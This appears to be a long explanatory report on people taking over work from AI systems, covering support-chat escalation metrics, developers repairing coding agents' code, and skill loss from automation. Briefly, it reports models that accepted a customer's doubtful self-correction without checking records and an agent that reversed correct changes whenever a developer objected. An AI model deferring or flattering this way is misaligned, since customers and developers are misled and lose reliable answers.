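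Zendesk makes a similar distinction between "verified" resolutions, which have some further sign that the customer got what she needed, and "contained" ones, which do not. Its main automation rate used to include only verified resolutions. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate has included both since May 2026, although Zendesk still charges only for verified ones. If 450 of 1,000 chats are verified and another 200 are contained, the rate rises from 45% to 65% with no change in the service. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past figures, so the rise may not show up on a chart.

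Figures for human support have the same weakness. Customers waiting in a chat queue often leave without closing the window, and a worker later greets someone who is no longer there. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.3% of the customers who gave up at one American telecoms company left this way, accounting for about one in eight of all its chats. As far as the researchers know, every company counts such customers as served. If this happened after an AI escalated a chat, the AI's record would show a correct handoff and the support team's record would show a completed chat, even though neither had helped the customer.

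### Better measures

Repeat contacts reveal some of these failures if the company links a customer's chats, emails and calls. But the repeat-contact rate means little by itself. At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact, and people had handled nearly all of them. Some of those customers may just have wanted to know when their refund would arrive.

The best remedy is a small control group. The shop could send a few randomly chosen customers straight to a person and compare their repeat contacts, ratings and later purchases with everyone else's. It would need about 1,550 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point rise from 43%. At five customers an hour, that would take less than two weeks.

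Ratings are useful in such a comparison, but only 17% of Taobao's chats had one. The shop could also phone a sample of the customers who left without saying anything and ask whether their problem was solved.

Even a customer's own confirmation can be wrong. *PersonaChatBench* includes a customer who doubts her own memory. A good assistant would check the record and tell her the result. When the company's policy did not require a check, the models did so in only 26% of chats, because they accepted it when she corrected herself and moved on. If the customer with the coat had wondered whether she had really used a gift card, a bot might have agreed that $120 was the full refund. She would have thanked it and left, and every measure based on her behaviour would have counted the chat as a success. Someone would have to compare the order with the payments to find the missing $60.

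### Specialist rescuers or mixed roles

A company also has to decide whether to have specialists take over chats from the AI or have the same people supervise the AI and handle ordinary chats, as Taobao did.

The case for specialists is that they could watch the AI more closely. Taobao's workers had other customers to deal with, and by the time the frustration alarm went off, the AI had often continued for several exchanges longer than it should have. In the flight-simulator experiments, people were very good at noticing failures when watching was their only job. Specialists could also get more practice at calming angry customers. After an alarm, a mixed worker at Taobao had to do this only about once every five or six days.

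One argument for mixed roles is that handling only takeovers would be stressful. Lu asks who would want to face angry customers all day, and says that specialists would need extra training, incentives and recognition. Specialists might also become less familiar with ordinary problems and, in time, lose some of their skill. Mixed workers at Taobao gave slightly better service on their other chats, and a company might lose that benefit if it separated the roles. But the experiment included no specialists, so it cannot show which arrangement is better.

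A separate team also has a cost in waiting time, because small queues are less efficient than large ones. Suppose that 20 of the 200 contacts an hour that reach the shop's 38 workers are angry customers, and that every case takes 10 minutes. By the Erlang C formula and its extension to queues with priorities, the average waits are:

| Arrangement | Angry customers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
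| All 38 share one queue | 43 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 4 specialists, 34 others | 10 minutes | 56 seconds |
| 5 specialists, 33 others | 2 minutes | 98 seconds |
| All 38 share, angry customers go first | 6 seconds | 47 seconds |

With four specialists, the customers the shop most needs to reach quickly wait the longest. Putting these customers at the front of a shared queue adds about four seconds to everyone else's wait. Specialists would have to be much better at the job to make up for the longer wait, unless the company is large enough to keep a big team of them busy.

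Specialists who only receive escalated chats would also have had no earlier contact with the customer. Survey data in *Customer Service Operations* (2026) suggest that customers strongly dislike a "cold" transfer, in which nobody passes on the context, and prefer a "warm" one, in which the first agent briefs the next. A mixed worker who has been watching the chat already has some of that context, while a specialist would depend on the handoff note.

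For most support desks, a shared team that answers angry customers first is probably the better starting point, with extra training for everyone who might take over. Pay would also need to change, because a worker on a flat fee per chat earns less per hour with every extra message. The company could pay for takeovers by the minute or extend the quality bonus to them. A bonus based on raw ratings would penalize workers for taking over chats with angry customers, so it would have to compare each takeover with others of the same kind.

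## What happens when people take over an agent's code

A developer who takes over half-finished code needs to know what it is for, how its parts fit together, why its author chose the design, and which parts have passed a test. In the invoice case, the developer knows the purpose because she asked for the fix, but she still has to work out the structure, which is one database and seven files that read it. She may never learn why the agent chose to store amounts in cents, or whether it tested the four files it changed.

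People who write code pick up this knowledge as they go because they make the choices themselves. Suppose an invoice lists twelve items at $1.00 each and the sales tax is 7.25%. If the program rounds the tax on each item, it charges 7 cents twelve times, or 84 cents. If it rounds once, on the total, it charges 87 cents. Someone who writes the tax function has to choose between the two and will probably remember doing so. Someone who reviews the agent's version sees a sensible line that rounds to the nearest cent and can approve it without noticing that there was a choice. A reviewer could look for alternatives to every line, but that would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

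### The web game experiment

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand a program that an agent helped them build. They had 54 computer science students make a web-based tic-tac-toe variant with a five-by-five board. Half the students, chosen at random, worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets a few lines long, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

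The experiment had four steps:

1. Students took a 12-question quiz on web programming.
2. They had up to 50 minutes to build the game, which the researchers scored against 15 rules.
3. They answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.
4. They had up to 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this step.

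The instructions for the game did not mention the last two steps, and only 16% of the students expected to have to extend their code.

Agent users built the game faster and more accurately, but they knew much less about it:

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
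| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users averaged about 67% across the four types, and chatbot users about 84%. The effect size (the gap divided by the typical spread of scores) was above 0.8, which researchers usually call large. Many agent users could hardly recognise their own program, since guessing would give 50% on the second question.

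The groups did equally well on the last question, which is the closest to what a takeover requires because someone repairing code has to predict what a change will do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The questions also included the relevant lines of code. People may be able to reason about unfamiliar code once they are shown the right lines, but have more trouble finding those lines themselves.

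### Why the head start disappeared

Agent users began the extension task with better programs, yet they scored only about 4 percentage points higher on it. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to split it into parts:

| How having had the agent affected the extension score | Percentage points |
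|---|---|
| Through a better program to start from | +17.7 |
| Through poorer understanding of the program | −20.4 |
| In other ways | +6.5 (could be chance) |
| Total | +3.8 (could be chance) |

Without the 17.7 points from their better starting programs, agent users would have been about 14 points behind. If two students started with equally good programs, the one who had written hers herself would be expected to extend it better.

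This reversal is less certain than the gap in understanding. The researchers randomly chose who got the agent, but they did not control how good each student's first program was. A student who made a nearly perfect game with a chatbot that refused to write it was probably a strong programmer, whereas weaker students could get one from the agent. So among students with equally good programs, the chatbot users tend to be strong programmers and the agent users average ones. The model adjusts for quiz scores, but twelve multiple-choice questions cannot measure all of a student's ability.

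A company that only wants a working game and a few extra features would have done well with the agent. In a takeover, though, the agent has failed, so the person taking over may not start with a better program, and she would still not understand it.

### Copying, accepting and reading

Of the 152 prompts that students sent to the agent, 79% copied the task's requirements. Students who sometimes restated a requirement in technical terms, for example by naming the page element to change, averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who copied at least once. But nearly everyone did so, and the 65% is therefore close to the average for all agent users.

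Scores differed more by how students reviewed the agent's edits. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, and the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file group had also done better on the quiz at the start, so their reviewing may not explain their higher scores. Even the file-by-file group scored below the average chatbot user. Agent users whose programs were shorter and had fewer comments also tended to understand their code better.

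Students had a fair idea of how well they understood their code, yet they still preferred the agent. Those who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the questions, although part of this reflects the difference between the two groups. In the Python experiment on silent defects, however, people were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. A manager may therefore learn more by asking developers whether they could explain the code than by asking whether it is right.

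The participants were students working for course credit, and the main file in the agent group averaged only 125 lines. A newer agent would probably leave fewer mistakes to repair, but it would give people less reason to read the code. The chatbot in the last step may have hidden some of the difficulty of working without help. The students answered questions about code they had finished minutes earlier, so they had little time to forget it.

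### Developers on real projects

Professionals working on familiar projects start with knowledge that the students lacked. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues from projects the developers had already contributed to. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the issue was valid, and solved 16 of the other 29.

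| What the developer did | Solved if they did | Solved if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote some code by hand | 11 of 14 | 5 of 15 |
| Gave the agent their own knowledge of the project | 14 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 10 of 19 | 6 of 10 |

Developers who split an issue into steps and gave the agent one step at a time solved 83% of issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. When an attempt at the whole issue failed, the developer had to understand the agent's change, the reasoning behind it and any edits to the tests before repairing the code.

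Most of the takeovers behind the favorable figures for writing code by hand were small. In 10 of the 14 issues, the developer only edited what the agent had written. Developers may also be more willing to step in when a fix is nearly right and success is already likely. The researchers had asked participants to use the AI for every task and make only small manual changes, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a developer stops using the agent and finishes the job alone.

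Developers went back to an earlier version in only 15% of issues, and otherwise tended to ask the agent to correct its own mistakes. One participant warned that this can mean continuing further with the agent's wrong approach. The warning is consistent with the evidence from AI successors, where strong models did better by starting again than by continuing a weaker model's work.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code but leaves the developer to run it. Twenty students, most with professional experience, used both. They got 60% of tasks right with the agent and 25% with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent about half as much of their own time with the agent as with Copilot. Yet 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though this preference was not quite statistically significant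 (*p* = 0.07). One said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. If so, an agent that fixes its own errors may give people fewer chances to learn how a program works.

A similar trade-off appears when developers join an existing project. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers such tasks with either a Copilot assistant or a Copilot agent. The agent cut the average time by 61.7% but did not significantly improve the correctness of the code. Its users moved from actively collaborating towards passively supervising. Finishing sooner is less useful if the aim is to learn the project.

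### Knowing where to look

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a takeover in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. They watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build a small management system with their own AI tools and, partway through, asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it.

Three developers who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Two more had typed hardly any of the code but found it just as quickly as the first three. Their teams had given the agent shared instructions on how to organise a program, so it had put everything where they expected. One of the two had also deliberately read the name of every function the agent created.

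Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on having written the code, read it or shared its conventions, and not on seniority. Their evidence does not rule out seniority. All three developers who could not find the code were juniors, compared with only one of the five fast developers, and a sample of 14 people is too small to separate the effect of experience from the other explanations.

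The finding about conventions is still useful because a company can act on it before anything goes wrong. If every program keeps its tax rules in the same folder and names its tests the same way, a developer who takes over doesn't have to learn the structure from scratch. Conventions help less with understanding the reasons for a choice, such as why a rounding function rounds each item separately.

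The researchers also surveyed 116 people, mostly software developers, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand. Only a quarter said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. That share was around one in ten among people with up to seven years' programming experience and about half among those with eight or more. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that many developers would begin a takeover without having read the code properly.

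### The fate of unfinished pull requests

Open-source projects keep a public record of what happens to agents' work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed accepted pull requests that five coding agents had submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the 4,505 they could follow for a full 30 days, 4.5% needed a later fix to the specific change. Compared with people's pull requests in the same projects over the same period, the agents' had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix.

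People opened 27.4% of the 263 fixes, the agent that did the original work opened 69.6%, and other agents opened the remaining 3.0%. A person therefore submitted a fix for at most 72 of the 4,505 accepted pull requests, or 1.6%. People opened 38% of the fixes to work by OpenAI's Codex but only 5% of those to GitHub Copilot's.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly finish their own work. However, the name on a pull request doesn't show who found the fault. A developer could notice a wrong tax amount, trace it to the rounding function and tell the agent exactly what to change, and the pull request would still be in the agent's name. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed within 30 days.

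Often, nobody took over the agent work that projects never accepted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests from agents and found that 228 of them (38%) closed without any meaningful human involvement. Another 188 closed for reasons related to the pull request itself, such as being replaced by a different one. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours sorting 326 rejected bug fixes by cause. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' summary, the most common causes were failed tests and another pull request having already solved the problem.

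Abandoning a pull request is often the right decision, since a developer may find it quicker to write her own code than to learn the agent's and repair it. But a company cannot leave a live database with half its amounts in dollars and half in cents. The open-source figures are therefore of little use for understanding the takeovers that matter most, where people cannot leave the work unfinished.

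### How much expertise still helps

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a broader view of what happens when an agent gets into difficulty, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each session's transcript, rated how much the user seemed to know about the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and judged whether the user had succeeded. A "verified" success needed hard evidence, such as a passing test.

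Some of the sessions ran into trouble, meaning errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Those sessions ended as follows, after adjustment for the type and estimated value of the work:

| Outcome of troubled sessions | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

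Most of the benefit of expertise comes from reaching an intermediate level, and knowing the subject matters more than being a programmer. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert on that script, even if she has never used its programming language. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

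The data come from the company that sells the tool, and its own model, Claude, judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. But experts' troubled sessions involved work worth about twice as much as novices', which suggests the problems were harder. A comparison on equally hard problems might show a larger benefit from expertise.

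More importantly, these users still had Claude. They could have recovered by telling it what was wrong and letting it try again, so the figures do not show how many could have finished the code by hand. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which suggests that many would have struggled. Someone who takes over after such a session knows what she wanted but has to find out how the agent tried to achieve it.

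### Handing the work to a second agent

A developer may not need to understand the code herself if an agent can explain or finish it, and relying on an agent this way is often reasonable. The public record contains many repairs by agents, and the Microsoft developers used 27% of their prompts to ask about existing code. A second agent works best when the files contain everything it needs and a reliable test can show whether the repair is right.

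An agent is less likely to succeed at a task if a similar agent has already failed at it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tasks are easy and an agent solves 99% of them, while the other 100 are hard and it solves 10%. It solves about 90% of tasks overall and fails at 99, of which 90 are hard. If a second agent of the same ability tries those 99 from the beginning, it solves about 18 of them, a success rate of 18% rather than the 90% a company might expect.

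The second agent's actual success rate depends on how much it differs from the first and what it inherits. In *Handoff Debt*, the AI successors failed on most of the tasks that still needed finishing. Trying a second agent costs little, so the company should usually do it, preferably starting from the last working version and using a test that the agent cannot edit. But the 81 tasks left over are almost all hard, and if each agent leaves its changes behind, the person who takes over has to understand two sets of unfamiliar code.

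A second agent also can't learn from the code what nobody wrote down, such as an unwritten agreement between the accountant and one customer to round tax on the total. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent whose explanation of the code seemed to contradict what one of the project's maintainers had written about the issue. An explanation is also a poor basis for a repair if it changes with the listener's opinion. Another developer lost confidence because the agent reversed its changes whenever he told it they were wrong.

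Even a correct explanation may not be enough for a developer to understand the code. In the web game experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, no better than those who copied the requirements. But in Anthropic's experiment with 52 mostly junior engineers, participants who used the AI to build understanding, for example by asking follow-up questions, showed stronger mastery. Participants in both experiments chose how to use the AI, so neither result shows how explanations affect understanding. As with a handoff note, a developer can check her understanding by predicting a result before she sees it.

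The plan fails completely when no agent is available, as in the September outages, or when company rules forbid sending the code to one. It also doesn't specify who decides that the work is finished. If a second agent reports that the invoices are now correct, someone still has to know enough about sales tax to choose test cases that would reveal any remaining errors.

### Longer tasks leave more to take over

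In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that public models could, about half the time, complete software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, but the two are not strictly comparable because the newer tasks are harder.

When a model fails at half of the 27-hour tasks it attempts, each failure could leave a developer with a large part of more than three working days' code. If understanding code took a quarter of the time needed to write it, a ratio invented here for illustration, she would need 15 minutes to understand the code for a one-hour task, but almost seven hours for a 27-hour task, before she could safely change anything.

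The web game experiment, the Copilot comparison by Chen and colleagues, the Microsoft study and the sessions in Bangladesh all used tasks or sessions of about an hour or less, so they may underestimate how hard takeovers have become. This is consistent with the pull request data, in which an accepted pull request with ten times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as another in the same project had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

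A team can limit how much unfinished work a person has to take over by splitting the task into stages. Suppose the agent does a 27-hour task in nine stages of about three hours, and each must end with a working program, passing tests and a saved version. If the agent fails in the seventh stage, the developer can discard up to about three hours' work and continue from the version saved after the sixth. She still has to know roughly how the first six stages fit together, which is more likely if she reviewed each one when it was finished. These short reviews are also easier to do properly than a single review of the whole task.

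She can also write part of the program herself. Several developers in the study by Latif and colleagues kept login features and database design for themselves, because mistakes there would have serious consequences. In the invoice case, the developer could write the rounding function and leave the seven files to the agent. If the agent stopped halfway, she would have to sort out some unfamiliar edits, but she would already know whether the tax on twelve $1.00 items should be 84 cents or 87.

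## How skill is lost when the AI does the routine work

A developer can keep the rounding function for herself only if she is still able to write one. If agents have written her code for two years, she may not be, and then *c*, the chance that she can make a repair, is low however good the notes and backups are. A company can end up without the skill in three ways, and each takes different evidence to show:

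| | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | A developer who used to write tax functions easily now struggles with one | The same people do worse without AI than before they started using it, and a comparison group does not |
| Failure to learn | A new developer has only ever asked an agent for tax functions | People randomly assigned to learn a task with AI do worse at it unaided than people who learned it without AI |
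| Losing touch | A developer who writes good tax functions doesn't know that the invoice database now holds cents | People do worse on a system they no longer work on than on an equally difficult one they use every day |

The difference affects the remedy, since a developer who has only lost touch with the invoice program may need just a few hours' reading. Press coverage tends to confuse the three. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, from June 2026, says that AI "degrades the abilities" of physicians and software engineers, but the engineers it describes were learning a library they had never used, so they had no skill with it to lose.

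### Why easy cases prepare people for hard ones

A support worker learns much of what she needs for hard cases from easy ones. To sort out the coat refund, she has to find the order, check which payments went through and send money in another form. Ordinary refunds and exchanges give her practice at all three. If she gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, she gets the whole case right about 86% of the time. If lack of practice lowers her success rate on each step to 80%, that falls to about 51%.

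People also learn what normal looks like from easy cases. A developer who has watched the invoice tests pass a hundred times will see $10,725.00 and immediately suspect that an amount in cents was treated as dollars.

Hard cases are worse for learning than routine ones. Several things may be wrong at once, so the worker can't tell which of her actions helped, and she may never hear how the case ended. With a customer waiting or a database damaged, nobody wants her to experiment, and a senior colleague may take over. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a precedent from robotic surgery. Once experts controlled the procedure from a console, they needed less help from trainees, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

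Support workers who handle escalated cases all day stay in practice, but newcomers would have more trouble learning the job because the AI would handle the routine cases they used to start on.

Software teams can lose practice altogether. In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) worries about this for engineers who repair broken online services, arguing that they "safely" develop a feel for how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. Kalache nonetheless likes the new AI tools, and built a prototype of a self-repairing system in 2012 while working as a reliability engineer at LinkedIn.

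Suppose a team of six engineers has 120 incidents a year, or 20 each. If AI resolves 90% of them, 12 remain, or two each. A new engineer would wait six months on average for her first incident, and that incident would be one the AI could not solve. Kalache's account is testimony from someone who knows the work. It gives good reason to expect a loss of skill, but it does not measure one.

### Learning a task with AI

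*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on learning. It reports the Anthropic experiment with 52 engineers, who all used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several parts of a program at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

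People who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant's users were not significantly faster, although all 26 finished both tasks and four of the other 26 ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores appeared at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior.

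The gap was widest on debugging questions, which come closest to testing what a takeover requires. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so its result is less certain than the overall gap.

They also watched recordings of the participants who had the assistant and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

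| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
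| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the library averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no assistant. The 12 who left the work to it averaged 33%. But the groups were small, and people chose how to use the assistant. The four who relied on it for debugging were also the slowest, so they may have found the tasks hardest.

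The session took about an hour. Participants earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn anything. At work, a developer would use the library again and might catch up. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because using an agent takes less thought than writing questions to an assistant.

Yao's study covers years instead of an hour, but its evidence is less direct. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI and inferred it from practice records. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections.

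Among users who had not reached the finals of two elite contests that prohibit AI, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern's strength corresponded to gaining 18 fewer rating points, or about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the finals, the pattern had no clear relationship with improvement. Among finalists of the university contest who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher (*p* = 0.055).

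Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI practise for them, leaving finalists who practise with its help. This fits the results, but so do other explanations. The change in practice pattern may partly reflect something other than AI, because it was not abrupt when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out and was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was least likely to get the answer right first time. When Yao included less active users, the finalists with a stronger pattern also improved significantly less. Even if the effect is real, it is small, at 6%. But people who enter programming contests for fun want to improve, which may protect them more than it would protect an employee with a deadline.

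A company may not notice that its new staff aren't learning, because their work looks fine. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with mentors in open-source projects, by reading mentors' discussions and interviewing 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor had accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the person couldn't use Git or run basic commands. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got AI-written answers. If a company counts such people in its reserve, it will overestimate *c*.

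### Experienced doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during some procedures. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without it. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

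The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Replying to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

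A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
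| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the data rule out a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate but are consistent with a fall to about 23%. The AI had not measurably helped these doctors, so they may have paid it little attention and had little to unlearn. The less experienced doctors gained practice during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

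Pedersen and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the studies' different results. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. This habit could carry over from one patient to the next, then fade once doctors stop using AI.

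The Polish situation is more relevant to human takeover, because a support worker who takes over a chat, or a developer whose agent has just stopped, was relying on AI minutes earlier. Even if they would recover their old habits after a few weeks without AI, they have to finish the work now.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than support agents and software developers have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed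 instrument.

This result is discouraging because support work and programming consist almost entirely of thinking. But Casner and colleagues tested a small group of pilots only once, and the pilots may never have been much better at those tasks. Hand skills can decay too. Budzyń and colleagues cite *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which Haslbeck and Hoermann linked lack of practice to poorer manual flying.

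### Programmers and support staff

There is little direct evidence that experienced programmers and support staff lose skills this way. The nearest case in office work is a group of accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in 2018. The accountants had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. This is only one group, but it shows that people can forget office work they once did regularly.

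The best evidence on support staff suggests that working with AI can build skill. In a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which Yao summarises, workers used an AI assistant that suggested replies. During outages, they still handled chats faster than they had before they first used the assistant, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. However, speed does not show whether they solved customers' problems. These workers also handled every chat themselves, whereas a bot that handles a routine refund from start to finish gives support staff nothing to learn from.

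Surveys show that programmers are getting less practice, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are less skilled. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again six months later. Most of the engineers (82%) said they spent less time writing code.

Developers probably write even less routine code now than they did then. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that AI writes or helps to write about 42% of committed code, a share projected to reach 65% by 2027. These percentages don't show how much practice developers still get, because the total amount of code they produce may also be growing.

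For experienced engineers, outdated knowledge of the system may be a more immediate problem than loss of skill, because it can happen even when their skills are intact. Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, describes engineers who used to know which services were fragile because they had recently repaired them. Now AI does many of those repairs, and when it fails, the engineers' knowledge of the system may be six months out of date. This too is testimony, from a firm with an interest in the problem, but a company could easily check it by asking each engineer which programs read the invoice database and comparing the answers with the access log.

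### Whether the old skills still matter

Some engineers think companies should let these skills go. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google is handing the operation of its services to AI. They call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. They say engineers should instead design the limits within which AI operates, check its performance and prepare the data used to test it.

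Training is worthwhile when **n·Δc·L > K**, where *n* is the number of takeovers a year that a skilled person could rescue, Δ*c* is how much training raises the chance of a repair, *L* is the loss from an unrepaired failure, and *K* is the yearly cost of the training.

Suppose the team with 12 remaining incidents a year could raise *c* from 60% to 80% by spending $30,000 on training, and each unrepaired incident costs $20,000. The training saves 12 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $48,000, which is more than it costs. If a better AI leaves only two incidents a year, the same training saves $8,000, and the team should stop paying for it unless an unrepaired incident costs more than $75,000. The last two incidents might well cost that much, because the failures that remain can be the worst ones.

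Employees can also safely forget a good deal. A developer who has to finish the invoice conversion needs to trace where the amounts go and work out why a test fails, but she can look up the exact wording of a command. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly for this reason. A company should list the skills a takeover would require before it decides which ones its staff will practise.

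Google's plan still requires people who can take over. At the second-highest of its five levels of AI autonomy, the AI acts alone in well-defined situations and people handle new ones. Only the highest level doesn't require people. Engineers also have to confirm which action fixed an incident, so that Google can test its AI against the right answer. Someone who has never fixed an incident would find it hard to judge which action worked.

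A related argument is that new skills replace the old ones. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Engineers now practise this every day, and it may be all they need when one agent fails and another can finish the job, but it doesn't help during an AI outage, when there is no agent to supervise.

Supervising the AI may also depend on the older skills. In Palcuie's (2026) *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a reliability engineer at Anthropic describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but weak at telling causes from coincidences. If Claude blames an outage on a software update that happened at the same time, the engineer has to know enough about the system to doubt that explanation.

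The most hopeful argument is that AI can teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares randomised trials with opposite results. In one with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who asked for finished text or solutions lost theirs or did worse.

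Experience may also matter. Yao describes a three-month trial in which some patent lawyers used AI and others did not, after which they all did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which may mean that AI taught some of them and did the work for others.

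*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, although the study covered only six doctors.

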